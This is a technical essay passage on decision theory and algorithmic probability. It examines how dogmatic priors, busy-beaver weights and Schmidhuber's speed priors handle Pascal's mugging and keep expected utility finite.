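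This seems backwards, because it lets a problem with decisions determine what to believe, when beliefs should come first. Defenders answer that Occam's razor has no better foundation. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If all 2^100 sequences of 100 tosses were equally likely beforehand, the next toss would still have an even chance of being tails. We accept the assumption that simple patterns are more likely because we couldn't learn anything without it, and we can't justify it by its past success without already relying on it.

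The comparison with Occam's razor supports dogmatism less than its defenders hope, because usefulness alone doesn't favour either Occam's razor or a penalty on utility over every alternative. A prior that favours simplicity except in one case, where it gives some bizarre favourite theory a high probability, would also let us learn about almost everything. A penalty that grows faster than utility, or a cap on utility, would also make expected utility finite.

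Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases his prior on experience instead. People can use the value of their past actions to form a normal or log-normal distribution for the value of the next one. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a value of 10^100 or more is about e^(−10^200/2), far below one in 10^100. This approach avoids the charge that the prior was worked out backwards from the decisions it should produce. But everyday choices seem a poor guide to whether a stranger has extraordinary powers, and the same reasoning would make people overconfident that rare disasters won't happen.

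Dogmatism about large finite payoffs still allows many ordinary long shots. A voter in a close election among N people has roughly a 1/N chance of changing the result, which affects about N people. Good evidence supports that chance, and the penalty for ten million people is only 23 bits.

Infinite payoffs are a harder case, because dividing by infinity leaves a weight of zero. Any gamble with infinite expected utility, such as the St Petersburg gamble, must also get zero weight. If it had any positive probability, a reckless agent would value that chance above any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, but who still spend nearly everything they have on looking for it instead of building a utopia.

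A probability of zero prevents this, but no evidence can raise it. Someone who woke up in heaven and lived there for thousands of years would still have to be certain that it would end. Defenders reply that a hallucination, or a very long but finite stay, would always be a better explanation than eternity. They also point out that the zero need only apply to our power to affect an infinite amount of value, so a dogmatist can still believe that the universe is infinite.

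## Priors that shrink faster than any computable function

A utility-divided prior gives finite expectations for one utility function but may not for another. If a single prior gave finite expectations for every computable utility function, people who disagreed about values could still hold the same beliefs about the world. Such priors exist, but no algorithm can approximate them from below.

### One utility function or all of them

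Let Q(n) be the probability that a given action's outcome is the whole number n. If Q(n) is positive for every n and an algorithm can approximate Q from below, then some computable utility function has an infinite expectation under Q.

To find one, run the algorithm on n until its estimate of Q(n) first rises above zero. This must happen eventually, because Q(n) is positive. Call this first positive estimate q(n). It is computable, and it is no larger than Q(n) because the estimates never fall. Now let

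U(n) = 1/q(n).

Each outcome adds Q(n) · U(n) ≥ 1 to the expected utility, so the sum over all n is infinite.

Under the prior 2^(−n), for example, the expectation of n is 2, that of n² is 6, and even that of 1.5^n is only 3. But the expectation of the utility function 4^n is 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which is infinite.

The proof also works if Q is positive at only infinitely many numbers. An algorithm can collect an increasing list of numbers whose estimates have turned positive, and U can be 1/q(n) on that list and zero elsewhere. The result therefore covers the computable priors over primitive recursive functions as well as the utility-divided prior. (Rescaling the weights to sum to one only multiplies expectations by a constant.)

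It also shows that a successful prior Q(n) must eventually fall below any positive computable function r(n) and stay there, however quickly r(n) falls. This is because the utility function 1/r(n) can have a finite expectation only if the terms Q(n)/r(n) tend to zero.

Apart from computability, nothing stands in the way. There are only countably many computable utility functions, so we can imagine them in a list U₁, U₂, U₃, … even though no algorithm can produce it. The weights

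2^(−n) / (1 + max over j ≤ n of |Uⱼ(n)|)

give each of them a finite expectation, since every term from n = j onwards adds at most 2^(−n) to the expectation of |Uⱼ|.

### Busy-beaver weights

A prior of this kind can keep the preference for short programs. Give each program of L bits that halts the weight

w = 2^(−L) / BB(2L),

where BB(2L) is the largest number that any halting program of at most 2L bits outputs.

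To check that this works, take any computable utility function U and round its absolute value up to a whole number. Suppose a program p of L bits outputs n. Another program can consist of the code for U, an instruction to apply it to the output of whatever program follows, and then p itself. This program is self-delimiting because p is, and it has L + c bits, where c depends on U but not on p. Its output is at least |U(n)|, so |U(n)| is at most BB(L + c). If L is at least c, then L + c is at most 2L, and

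w · |U(n)| ≤ 2^(−L) · BB(L + c)/BB(2L) ≤ 2^(−L).

These contributions add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Only finitely many programs are shorter than c bits, and each contributes a finite amount. The expected utility is therefore finite, and rescaling the weights does not change that.

In binary lambda calculus, for example, applying the number n to the number 4 gives 4^n, which adds 28 bits to the program for n. The utility function 4^n therefore has c = 28, and every program of 28 bits or more contributes at most 2^(−L).

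The argument of BB has to exceed L by an amount that grows without bound, as 2L and L + log₂ L both do. Dividing by BB(L) would not be enough, because infinitely many programs output the largest number possible for their length, and the utility function 4^n gives such an output a utility of 4^BB(L), which is far greater than 2^L · BB(L).

If the hypotheses are functions, the same proof works with the action included in the fixed part of the program. The prior then gives positive weight to every total computable function, but de Blanc's theorem does not apply to it, because no positive computable function is a lower bound on its weights. If one were, its reciprocal would be a computable upper bound on BB(2L), which is impossible.

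An algorithm can still approximate these weights by running all programs of up to 2L bits for longer and longer and using the largest output so far as its estimate of BB(2L). The estimated weight of a program rises from zero when the program halts, then falls whenever the estimate of BB(2L) rises. These changes eventually stop because only finitely many programs are involved, but nobody can tell when the last one has happened. The prior is therefore limit-computable, but the result about approximation from below shows that it cannot be lower semicomputable.

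A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. With one, an algorithm could run only the programs that halt and take the largest output. This is why busy beaver functions are, as Andreev says, computable with such an oracle.

Nobody appears to have defended busy-beaver weights in print. The closest remark is in the online discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, where a participant writes that the busy beaver function will blow up any utility function that doesn't tend to zero "uncomputably fast". This condition fits the weights better than the utilities, since a bounded utility function is safe even if it doesn't tend to zero.

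### Chance hypotheses

These proofs assume that each program predicts a definite outcome. Suppose instead that, under some hypothesis, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the outcome is the number of tosses, n. With the utility function 2^n, this is a St Petersburg gamble, which has infinite expected utility. Any hypothesis that gives computable, positive probabilities to infinitely many numbers also has infinite expected utility under some computable utility function.

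A prior that works for every computable utility function must therefore give zero probability to every chance process of this kind, including ordinary ones. It can still give positive probability to hypotheses that spread their probability over a finite list of outcomes for each action, if a program can compute the list. A program of L + c bits can then output the largest utility on the list, as before.

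### What the prior can learn

The usual limit on prediction errors, log₂(1/w), becomes

L + log₂ BB(2L).

Such a prior looks disastrous. A 49-bit program in binary lambda calculus can output a number larger than Graham's number, so every hypothesis of 25 bits or more starts with a weight below 1 divided by Graham's number. For a hypothesis of L bits, no computable function of L is an upper bound on log₂ BB(2L).

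For hypotheses that predict every bit with certainty, however, the true cost is much smaller, because the prior penalises the rivals too. Suppose the shortest program that still fits the data has l bits. All the programs that fit have a total weight of at most 1/BB(2l), and the shortest one alone has a weight of 2^(−l)/BB(2l). Each error at least halves the total. The predictor can therefore make at most l errors while some l-bit program survives, plus one more that eliminates the last of them. Adding l + 1 errors for each length from 1 to L gives

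number of errors ≤ L(L + 3)/2.

For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, this is 501,500 errors, compared with 1,000 under the Solomonoff prior. Someone with busy-beaver weights in effect believes the shortest program that fits the data, and switches to a longer one only when new data contradict it.

Statistical evidence never rules out a hypothesis completely, so the full penalty applies. Suppose the only two hypotheses are a fair coin, with a 30-bit program, and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, with a 50-bit program. Their weights are 2^(−30)/BB(60) and 2^(−50)/BB(100). If the coin really is biased, the tosses provide on average about one bit of evidence per 3,500 tosses. Under the Solomonoff prior, the biased coin starts 20 bits behind, and closing that gap takes about 70,000 tosses. Under busy-beaver weights, it starts a further log₂(BB(100)/BB(60)) bits behind. Applying a number N to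 2 gives 2^N and adds 18 bits to the program. Doing this twice adds 36 bits, so BB(100) is at least 2^(2^BB(60)), and the number of tosses needed is larger than Graham's number.

No computable function of program length can bound such delays, since such a function would also give a computable bound on BB. A prior with this property is a poor guide for any science that relies on statistics.

### The stranger's offer

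The stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, so its weight is 2^(−1000)/BB(2000). Before any evidence arrives, the story adds less than 1/G of a life to the expected value of paying, where G is Graham's number. The same bound holds if the stranger promises 3↑↑↑3 lives, or any other number that the 1,000 bits can describe.

The passer-by's decision depends on how the story compares with other explanations of what he has seen. Suppose an ordinary explanation fits equally well and is at least nine bits shorter. Since 18 extra bits are enough to turn N into 2^N, BB(2000) is at least 2^BB(1982). The odds in favour of the story are then below BB(1982)/2^BB(1982), which is so small that multiplying by a googolplex makes no practical difference, and the passer-by keeps his five dollars.

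If the ordinary explanation is only one bit shorter, this argument doesn't protect the passer-by. BB(2000) may not be much larger than BB(1998), so he may still find the story probable enough that he pays. If the story is the shortest explanation that fits, he will probably believe it.

The prior also penalises modest claims as heavily as extravagant ones. A 1,000-bit story in which the stranger buys him a coffee gets the same weight as the story about a googolplex lives. The utility-divided prior would hardly penalise the coffee story. But if the googolplex story is true and predicts every observation exactly, the limit on errors is 501,500 under this prior, compared with 3.3 × 10^100 under the utility-divided prior.

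A finite expectation may also be enormous. The proof limits the contribution of an individual program only if the program is at least c bits long, where c is the length of the code for the utility function. If someone's utility function takes a million bits to encode, the proof sets no useful limit on what a 1,000-bit program can contribute.

The passer-by can't calculate BB(2000), but he can prove that it is larger than a googolplex, and that is enough for him to decide. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, describes a similar case. Someone who gives an event a probability of 1/BB(100) and stands to win BB(101) can decide whether to bet without computing either number.

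### Enlarging the class instead

Other work on limit-computable priors instead gives large numbers more weight. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber considers machines that can revise what they have already printed. One kind may make any change that moves its output later in alphabetical order. A program on such a machine may run forever even though its output settles.

Such a program can describe BB(1000) very briefly. It runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits and prints a row of ones as long as the largest output so far. The row gets longer whenever one of them halts with a larger output, which moves it later in alphabetical order, and it eventually stops growing at BB(1000) ones. Apart from a fixed part, the program needs only the number 1,000, which takes about 17 bits, while an ordinary program for BB(1000) needs about 1,000 bits.

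Feeding random bits to a universal machine of this kind gives what Schmidhuber calls a cumulatively enumerable measure. For such a measure, an algorithm can approximate from below the total probability of all strings from x onwards in alphabetical order. The probability of x is the difference between two such totals, so it is limit-computable. Schmidhuber proves that one of these measures dominates all the others and the Solomonoff prior. *The New AI* recommends this measure over the Solomonoff prior because it dominates more and is also limit-computable.

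The table shows which classes contain a member that dominates the whole class.

| Class of priors | Dominating member |
|---|---|
| Computable | None |
| Lower semicomputable | The Solomonoff prior |
| Cumulatively enumerable | Schmidhuber's universal measure |
| Limit-computable | None |

Hutter derives the last row from the first. His proof that no computable prior dominates all computable priors still works if every algorithm has a halting oracle. The functions that an algorithm with a halting oracle can calculate to any accuracy are exactly the limit-computable ones, so no limit-computable prior dominates all the others. A weighted average of all limit-computable priors dominates each of them, but it is not limit-computable. There is also no largest class of priors that a limit-computable prior can dominate.

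Dominating a larger class can't make expected utilities finite, because it only adds lower limits on the probabilities. A prior that dominates the Solomonoff prior has a tail at least as heavy, up to a constant factor. In Schmidhuber's case the tail is much heavier, because the weight of BB(1000) rises from roughly 2^(−1000) to roughly 2^(−17), up to constant factors. This would make a stranger's promise to save BB(1000) lives far more believable.

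### Worlds that produce busy beaver numbers

The reason for enlarging the class is that the world might not be computable. In the discussion with Dai, Abram Demski argues that an uncomputable universe is conceivable, so a universal prior should include it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the Solomonoff prior doesn't assume a computable universe. The guarantee on its log loss is relative to every computable predictor, and it holds whatever the world is like.

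Dai answers with a game that counts correct guesses. A being with a halting oracle uses Putnam's construction to make every guess by the Solomonoff predictor wrong. A rival that always guesses 0 is right whenever the Solomonoff predictor guesses 1, which Dai argues must happen infinitely often, so the rival's lead grows without limit. Yudkowsky's point about log loss still holds, because the Solomonoff probabilities can approach one half, so that each wrong guess adds almost no extra loss. But an agent that has to act on its best guess may care about the number of mistakes.

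The problem is worse for busy-beaver weights when the stakes grow. Suppose a stranger saves BB(2^m) lives on day m. No program can generate this sequence, so the rule has zero weight under both the Solomonoff prior and busy-beaver weights. But for any finite record, some program reproduces it. After day 10, when he saves BB(1024) lives, the shortest programs that fit the record are about 1,000 bits long, and the shortest that also predict BB(2048) lives for day 11 are about 2,000 bits long.

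Under the Solomonoff prior, the correct prediction for day 11 has odds of very roughly one in 2^1000, but with BB(2048) lives at stake, the expected number of lives is still enormous. Under busy-beaver weights, the odds are about BB(2048)/BB(4096), so the expected number is close to zero. The passer-by would see no reason to help the stranger continue and would make the same mistake every day. A mathematician who guessed the rule could do better, even without being able to calculate the next number.

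Schmidhuber's universal measure gives this rule positive weight, because a program that revises its output can print the whole sequence. We could also apply busy-beaver weights to programs with a halting oracle, replacing BB with the largest output of such a program. The stranger's rule would then have positive weight, and expectations would be finite for every limit-computable utility function. But the new prior would no longer be limit-computable, and it would exclude a stranger who saved lives according to the new, faster-growing function.

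Dai argues that this continues at every level. He adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". Given any definable prior P, let xₙ be the first object that P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑n). A second prior can give each xₙ a probability of about 1/3^n, which exceeds P's by a factor that grows without limit. P therefore doesn't dominate the second prior, even though the second prior's definition is only slightly longer than P's.

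## Priors that penalise computing time

The Solomonoff prior gives a program the same weight whether it finishes in ten steps or in a googolplex. A speed prior divides that weight by the program's running time, which makes the prior computable. It also lowers the probability of many hypotheses with enormous stakes, because a world with a googolplex lives should take a very long time to compute. Whether this makes expected utility finite depends on how much value a program can produce per step.

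### Levin's complexity Kt

Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts time as well as length:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) }

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Adding one bit to a program's length raises its score as much as doubling its running time, and lower scores are better. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints x in about a trillion steps (2^40), and a 1,030-bit program prints it in about a million (2^20). Their scores are 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 and 1,030 + 20 = 1,050, so the shorter program has the lower score. If the shorter program took 2^60 steps, its score would be 1,060, and the faster program would have the lower score.

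Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once an algorithm has found a program with a score of k, any better program must be shorter than k bits and finish in fewer than 2^k steps, so the algorithm can try every program within those limits.

### The FAST procedure

Schmidhuber looks for the most efficient way to run every program at once. A simple method gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. Each program then runs at a constant fraction of its full speed, but the fraction may be tiny. A 20-bit program might be the millionth on the list and get one step in every 2^1,000,000.

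Schmidhuber's FAST procedure, adapted from a search method of Levin's, instead divides computing time among programs according to their length. In each phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, restarting it from the beginning each time.

| Phase | 1-bit programs | 2-bit programs | 3-bit programs | 4-bit programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 steps | 1 step | – | – |
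| 3 | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step | – |
| 4 | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |

A 20-bit program gets roughly one step in a million. Repeating the earlier phases wastes little computing time, because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before.

A program p that needs t steps finishes in the first phase that allows it t steps, which is the smallest i with i ≥ |p| + log₂ t. For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes in phase 20, which allows it 1,024 steps. The string x therefore first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number.

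### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber imagines that some process with limited resources computes every possible universe, including ours. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) therefore postulates that the total probability of all data that take more than t steps to compute by the most efficient method is inversely proportional to t. In *Speed Prior*, a lecture for Serious Science, he compares this to the files on a computer. Most took microseconds to compute, a few took hours, and very few took days.

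Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the last, the postulate suggests giving it half the probability. Phase i gets 2^(−i), and within a phase each program gets its usual 2^(−|p|). Schmidhuber's speed prior is therefore

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|), where the inner sum runs over programs p that print x in phase i.

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) rewrite this as a single sum over programs. A program that finishes in phase i also finishes in every later phase, so its phases have a total probability of 2^(−i) + 2^(−i−1) + … = 2 · 2^(−i). Its first phase is |p| + log₂ t, rounded up, which makes 2^(−i) equal to 2^(−|p|)/t within a factor of two. Multiplying by the program's own 2^(−|p|) gives, up to a constant factor,

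S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), where the sum runs over programs p that print x.

This formula penalises a program's length twice. A longer program is less likely to come up in a series of coin tosses, and FAST also gives it less time, so it finishes in a later and less probable phase.

Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

Each term is 2 to the minus the program's score under Kt. The table compares the weights of three programs.

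| Length | Steps | Solomonoff prior | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 bits | 2^40 | 2^(−90) | 2^(−130) | 2^(−220) |
| 100 bits | 2^20 | 2^(−100) | 2^(−120) | 2^(−220) |
| 120 bits | 2^10 | 2^(−120) | 2^(−130) | 2^(−250) |

Saving one bit of length makes up for twice the running time under S_Kt and four times the running time under S_Fast.

Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate. Under S_Kt, a program that takes more than t steps has a weight below 2^(−|p|)/t, and by Kraft's inequality such weights add up to at most 1/t. Under both priors, slow programs also lose influence as the data get longer. If one program prints n bits in n² steps and another prints the same bits in n³, the slower one's weight relative to the faster one's shrinks by a factor of n, although both fit the data. Filan and colleagues know of no other distributions with both properties.

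### What speed priors can learn

Suppose an L-bit program prints the first n bits of the true sequence in t(n) steps. Its weight under S_Kt is 2^(−L)/t(n), so the usual limit on errors, log₂(1/w), becomes

number of errors in the first n guesses ≤ L + log₂ t(n).

Under S_Fast the limit is 2L + log₂ t(n), plus a constant. If L is 1,000 and t(n) is n², the limit for S_Kt is 1,040 errors after a million bits and 1,080 after a trillion. Under the Solomonoff prior it is 1,000 however long the sequence gets. Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors make only logarithmically many errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that t(n) is at most some fixed power of n. If t(n) is 2^n instead, the limit for S_Kt is L + n, which is useless because n guesses can never produce more than n errors.

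For sequences that involve chance, Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities μ. They assume that an algorithm can calculate μ to within a constant factor in polynomial time. If each prediction costs between 0 and 1, and the ideal predictor's expected loss over n predictions is L*, then S_Kt's expected loss exceeds it by at most

2D + 2√(L* · D),

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, the ideal predictor always guesses heads and expects 250,000 errors in a million tosses. If D were 100, S_Kt would make at most 10,200 more.

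Nobody has proved a comparable result for S_Fast, because it counts program length twice. A typical record of 1,000 fair coin tosses has no program much shorter than 1,000 bits. S_Kt gives the record a probability of about 2^(−1000), reduced by a factor that is polynomial in the number of tosses. For S_Fast, the same proof guarantees a probability of only about 2^(−2000). The shortfall grows by one bit per toss, so the resulting limit on errors is uninformative. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable result holds for S_Fast.

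They also compare S_Kt with a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that predicts easily computed probabilities and runs in polynomial time. Vovk's method requires the user to choose one polynomial as the time limit in advance, whereas S_Kt covers all polynomials at once.

### Calculating a speed prior

The Solomonoff prior isn't computable because a short program that is still running may yet halt and add its full weight. Under S_Kt, a three-bit program that has run for a million steps can add at most an eighth of a millionth. Long programs can't add much either, because reading k bits takes at least k steps. After running FAST for k phases, an algorithm has missed only programs that are longer than k/2 bits or slower than 2^(k/2) steps, and together they add at most

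2/k + 2^(−k/2).

(The published proof omits programs that are both fairly long and fairly slow. Including them changes the bound slightly but not the result.) For S_Fast, the missing amount is at most 2^(−k), which shrinks much faster.

Suppose the probability of x is 2^(−20) and we want to compute it to within 1%. For S_Fast, 27 phases, or about seven billion steps, are enough. For S_Kt, this method takes about 210 million phases, and the number of steps has 63 million digits.

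| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences generated in polynomial time | Logarithmically many errors | Logarithmically many errors |
| Chance processes with probabilities estimable in polynomial time | Unknown | Extra loss of at most order √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior on any n bits | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| Time on a sequence generated in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

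Filan and colleagues use Putnam's construction to prove that no algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time on every string. If one could, Putnam's sequence would take only polynomial time to generate, so the prior would have to learn to predict it, which the construction rules out. The exact time needed is unknown, so there may be a way to approximate S_Kt in much less than doubly exponential time.

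Recent work on fixed time limits avoids some of these difficulties by sampling. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) uses a time-bounded universal distribution, which is the distribution of outputs when a universal machine runs random programs for a limited time. Roughly speaking, its probabilities can be calculated efficiently only if there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which cryptography depends on. The paper's learning method needs only approximate samples from the distribution, so it doesn't have to calculate the probabilities.

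*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) studies how to sample the next part of the data from such a distribution. An earlier procedure took time exponential in the data's computational depth, which measures how much shorter a program for the data can be if it has unlimited time. The new procedure gives the programs the earlier data as free advice, which lets it run in polynomial time for most positions in the data.

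### Losing dominance

A speed prior doesn't dominate even the simplest distributions. Printing n zeros takes at least n steps, so S_Kt gives a run of n zeros a probability of at most 1/n. A distribution that puts all its probability on endless zeros gives the same run a probability of 1, so the ratio of the two probabilities grows without limit as n increases. Every infinite sequence has probability zero under both speed priors, or as Schmidhuber puts it, "infinite futures have measure zero".

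S_Kt can still give the next zero a high probability, because the probabilities of alternative sequences shrink as well. It also keeps a weaker form of dominance. If an algorithm can estimate μ in polynomial time, then S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in the length of x. This polynomial adds only a logarithmic term to the error bound.

A prior must lose dominance for expected utility to be finite, since any prior with dominance has an infinite mean. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to weights of 2^(−L)/t, because a computable lower bound on them would give a computable upper bound on running times, which is impossible.

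### Value in proportion to time

Let each hypothesis be a program that computes a complete history and then halts. If it has L bits and takes t steps, its weight is 2^(−L)/t. Suppose a history that takes t steps to compute never has a value above c · t in absolute terms. Each program then contributes at most

[2^(−L) / t] · c · t = c · 2^(−L),

and all of them together contribute at most c. Expected value is finite, even though histories can be arbitrarily long and valuable.

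This protection can disappear if value grows even slightly faster than time. Let the value of a history be t^(1+ε) for some ε above zero. A program can compute 2^(2^m) from a stored number m, count up to it and stop. Its length L is about C + log₂ m + 2 log₂ log m bits, where C is the length of everything except m. It contributes 2^(−L) · t^ε to the sum. With ε = 0.01 and m = 20, t^ε is more than 2^10,000, while L is only about C + 9. The contributions grow without limit as m rises, so the sum diverges. It diverges even if value is t · log* t, because a program of similar length can count up to a tower of 2^m twos. S_Fast has the same threshold, since counting the length twice changes little when L grows so slowly.

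Many utility functions grow much faster than this. A program can write a number with t binary digits in about t steps if the digits follow a simple pattern. If the utility function treats the output as a number of lives, the value can be as large as 2^t, and expected utility diverges.

### The stranger's computer

In the running case, the result depends on whether a program for the stranger's story has to compute the lives or only print their number. A googolplex has about 3.3 × 10^100 binary digits. If the program prints these digits, dividing by computing time lowers its weight from 10^(−301) to about 10^(−402). The expected number of lives saved is still about 10^(10^100 − 402), so the passer-by pays.

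In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger claims to run our world as a simulation from a universe with easy access to vast computing power, and the people he offers to save live in his other simulations. A program that computes this whole history would have to compute those people too. If each life takes at least s steps, N lives take at least N · s, and the story contributes at most 2^(−1000)/s lives however large N is.

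The passer-by also has to compare the story with an ordinary explanation of what he sees. Suppose the ordinary explanation is d bits shorter and takes t₀ steps. The odds of the story are at most 2^(−d) · t₀/(N · s), so the expected number of lives is at most

2^(−d) · t₀ / s.

The promised number N cancels, but the limit on the value of paying still depends on the running time of the ordinary world. If our universe takes t₀ = 10^120 steps and a life takes s = 10^20, then t₀/s is 10^100. A story 400 bits longer than the ordinary explanation then adds less than 10^(−19) of a life to the value of paying. For a story only 300 bits longer, the limit is about five billion lives, which is too high to justify refusing. The limit is higher when the ordinary world does a lot of computing besides its inhabitants' lives, because the story's extra computing is then penalised less relative to that world.

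If the program computes the lives one at a time, the passer-by needs at least about as much evidence as under the utility-divided prior. But the speed prior doesn't depend on anyone's values. The songbird lover and her neighbour would reduce the probability of the songbird story equally, because the birds take the same time to compute for both.

*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* derives a similar penalty from the size n of the world that the stranger claims to come from. The plausibility of such a world is proportional to 1/n². One factor of 1/n comes from ignorance about n. The other comes from the chance that our universe would have its actual size, which falls as n grows because a larger world could simulate more universes of different sizes. The passer-by should therefore be less willing to pay as n grows. This works for any single offer of up to n lives, but adding up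 the offers for every n gives a sum proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

### Histories that continue

The same sum appears if we use the speed prior to predict bits one at a time. A program doesn't have to halt there, and its weight falls as its output gets longer. The missing probability can represent the chance that history stops.

Take an L-bit program that adds one life at every step forever. Under S_Kt, its contribution to the probability that history reaches N lives is 2^(−L)/N. The expected number of lives is the sum of these probabilities,

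2^(−L) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …),

which is infinite. Schmidhuber notes a related fact about GUESS, a coin-tossing procedure that samples from his prior. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, it allows itself 2^i steps. This is a St Petersburg gamble that pays in computing time, and its expected running time is infinite.

If the stranger's program stops after N lives, it contributes about 2^(−1000) · ln N lives. If N is a googolplex, that is only 2 × 10^(−201) lives, so the passer-by refuses. If N is 3↑↑↑3, ln N is far larger than a googolplex, so the passer-by pays. The linear threshold therefore holds only if the weight of a history depends from the start on its total running time. If histories can continue indefinitely, value has to grow more slowly than time. Value that grows as the square root of the number of lives would be slow enough here.

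### What counts as a step

Changing the universal machine changes probabilities under the Solomonoff prior by at most a constant factor, but it has a larger effect on speed priors. Filan and colleagues assume only that their machine can simulate any other with a polynomial slowdown. *The New AI* recommends machines with several work tapes, because a machine with one tape may need the square of the time they take.

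A slowdown of this kind makes little difference to prediction. If t(n) becomes t(n)², the limit on errors rises from L + log₂ t(n) to L + 2 log₂ t(n). But the slowdown can determine whether expected value is finite. Suppose the reference machine is a three-dimensional grid of cells that all update at once. An active region that starts as one cell can grow to about t³ cells in t steps, with about t⁴ updates in total. If each update can support a fixed amount of value, value grows like t⁴ and its expectation diverges.

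Counting every update as a separate step would fix this, and so would dividing the weights by t⁴. In general, dividing the weights by a function g(t) keeps expected value finite if value is at most proportional to g(t), and the limit on errors becomes L + log₂ g(t(n)). Any fixed power of t is acceptable, because it adds only a multiple of log₂ t(n) to the limit. To allow for programs that write numbers in binary, however, g(t) would have to be about 2^t, which would make the limit L + t(n). Since printing n bits takes at least n steps, that limit would be at least n and would no longer guarantee any learning.

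A second difficulty is that a program may not need to compute the same life twice. It could compute one happy life, store the result and record that it occurs a googolplex times. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm uses this kind of shortcut. It stores the results for repeated patterns in the Game of Life, a simple grid-based world, and can skip over enormous numbers of generations when the pattern is regular enough. If each recorded repetition has the full value of a life, value can again grow faster than computing time. If only the computation has value, the repetitions count as one life. If the lives all have to differ, the program must spend at least some time on each.

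The stranger could also promise one life instead of many and claim that it will be a googolplex times as happy as any other. Computing one mind takes a modest amount of time, and the program can state the number separately. A defender of the speed prior might reply that stronger feelings need more computing, so labelling a life "googolplex" adds no happiness. This may be true, but it is an assumption about minds and value that isn't part of the prior. The finite result needs a limit on the value of each step of computing, though not on total value.

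### Cheap copies of an expensive universe

The penalty on time also applies to worlds with ordinary stakes. Quantum theory in general needs 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, to describe 300 particles with two states each. The known general methods for simulating such a system on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. For a universe with 10^80 such particles, the penalty could be around 10^80 bits.

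A program could save nearly all of this time by computing only what people observe, when they observe it. Even if the extra instructions took a billion bits, this fake universe would be about 2^(10^80) times as probable as the real one. Evidence can't correct this if the fake universe reproduces every observation so far. Someone who used this prior would be almost certain that distant galaxies are only images, and perhaps that most other people are too.

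This would make large stakes improbable for a bad reason. A fake world that takes little computing time contains few lives besides those being observed, so helping distant or future people would seem almost pointless.

The problem is milder for a universe without quantum effects. If the running time were proportional to the number of atoms, a universe with 10^80 atoms would carry a penalty of only 266 bits relative to a universe with one. A fake whose program was 1,000 bits longer would then be less probable than the original.

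One answer is to use a quantum computer as the reference machine. It computes the same functions as an ordinary computer but can simulate many quantum systems in polynomial time. The penalty on our universe would then be a few hundred or a few thousand bits, depending on the polynomial. But the reason for choosing this machine comes from physics experiments, and a prior is supposed to be chosen before seeing any evidence.

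### Schmidhuber's predictions about physics

Schmidhuber accepts that the speed prior conflicts with mainstream physics and treats the conflict as a source of predictions. He assumes that a deterministic program computes our universe and that the speed prior gives the probabilities of such programs. In *The New AI* he lists four consequences:

- The universe will probably not get many times older than it is now. The probability that it lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n).
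- Events that look random, such as the decay of neutrons or measurements on entangled particles, follow the output of a fast pseudorandom generator.
- Large-scale quantum computing will not work well, because it would need exponentially growing resources.
- Algorithms that depend on truly random input from the environment will not scale well.

Under the first prediction, a universe that is 13.8 billion years old has at most about a one in a thousand chance of reaching an age of 14 trillion years. Schmidhuber adds that the prediction could fail if the early universe was much harder to compute than the later one.

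A successful search would confirm the second prediction, but a failed one can't refute it, because data can look random even when a short program produces it, as the second billion binary digits of π do. Gaps in the data also make patterns harder to find. Someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 may not recognise the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100. Experiments on entangled particles do restrict what the generator could be like, and Schmidhuber expects it to link distant events. As of 2026, nobody has reported finding such a generator.

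In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study when a search of this kind is worth continuing. They track the length of the shortest program that produces some data within a time limit. As the limit increases, this length falls whenever a shorter program has time to finish. They prove that the chance of another fall shrinks exponentially with the gap since the last one, and find the same trend in experiments with three simple kinds of computer. Of the three priors they compare, the speed prior is the most conservative about later discoveries. They don't discuss particle decay, but their result suggests that a long search without progress should lower a believer's hopes of finding the generator.

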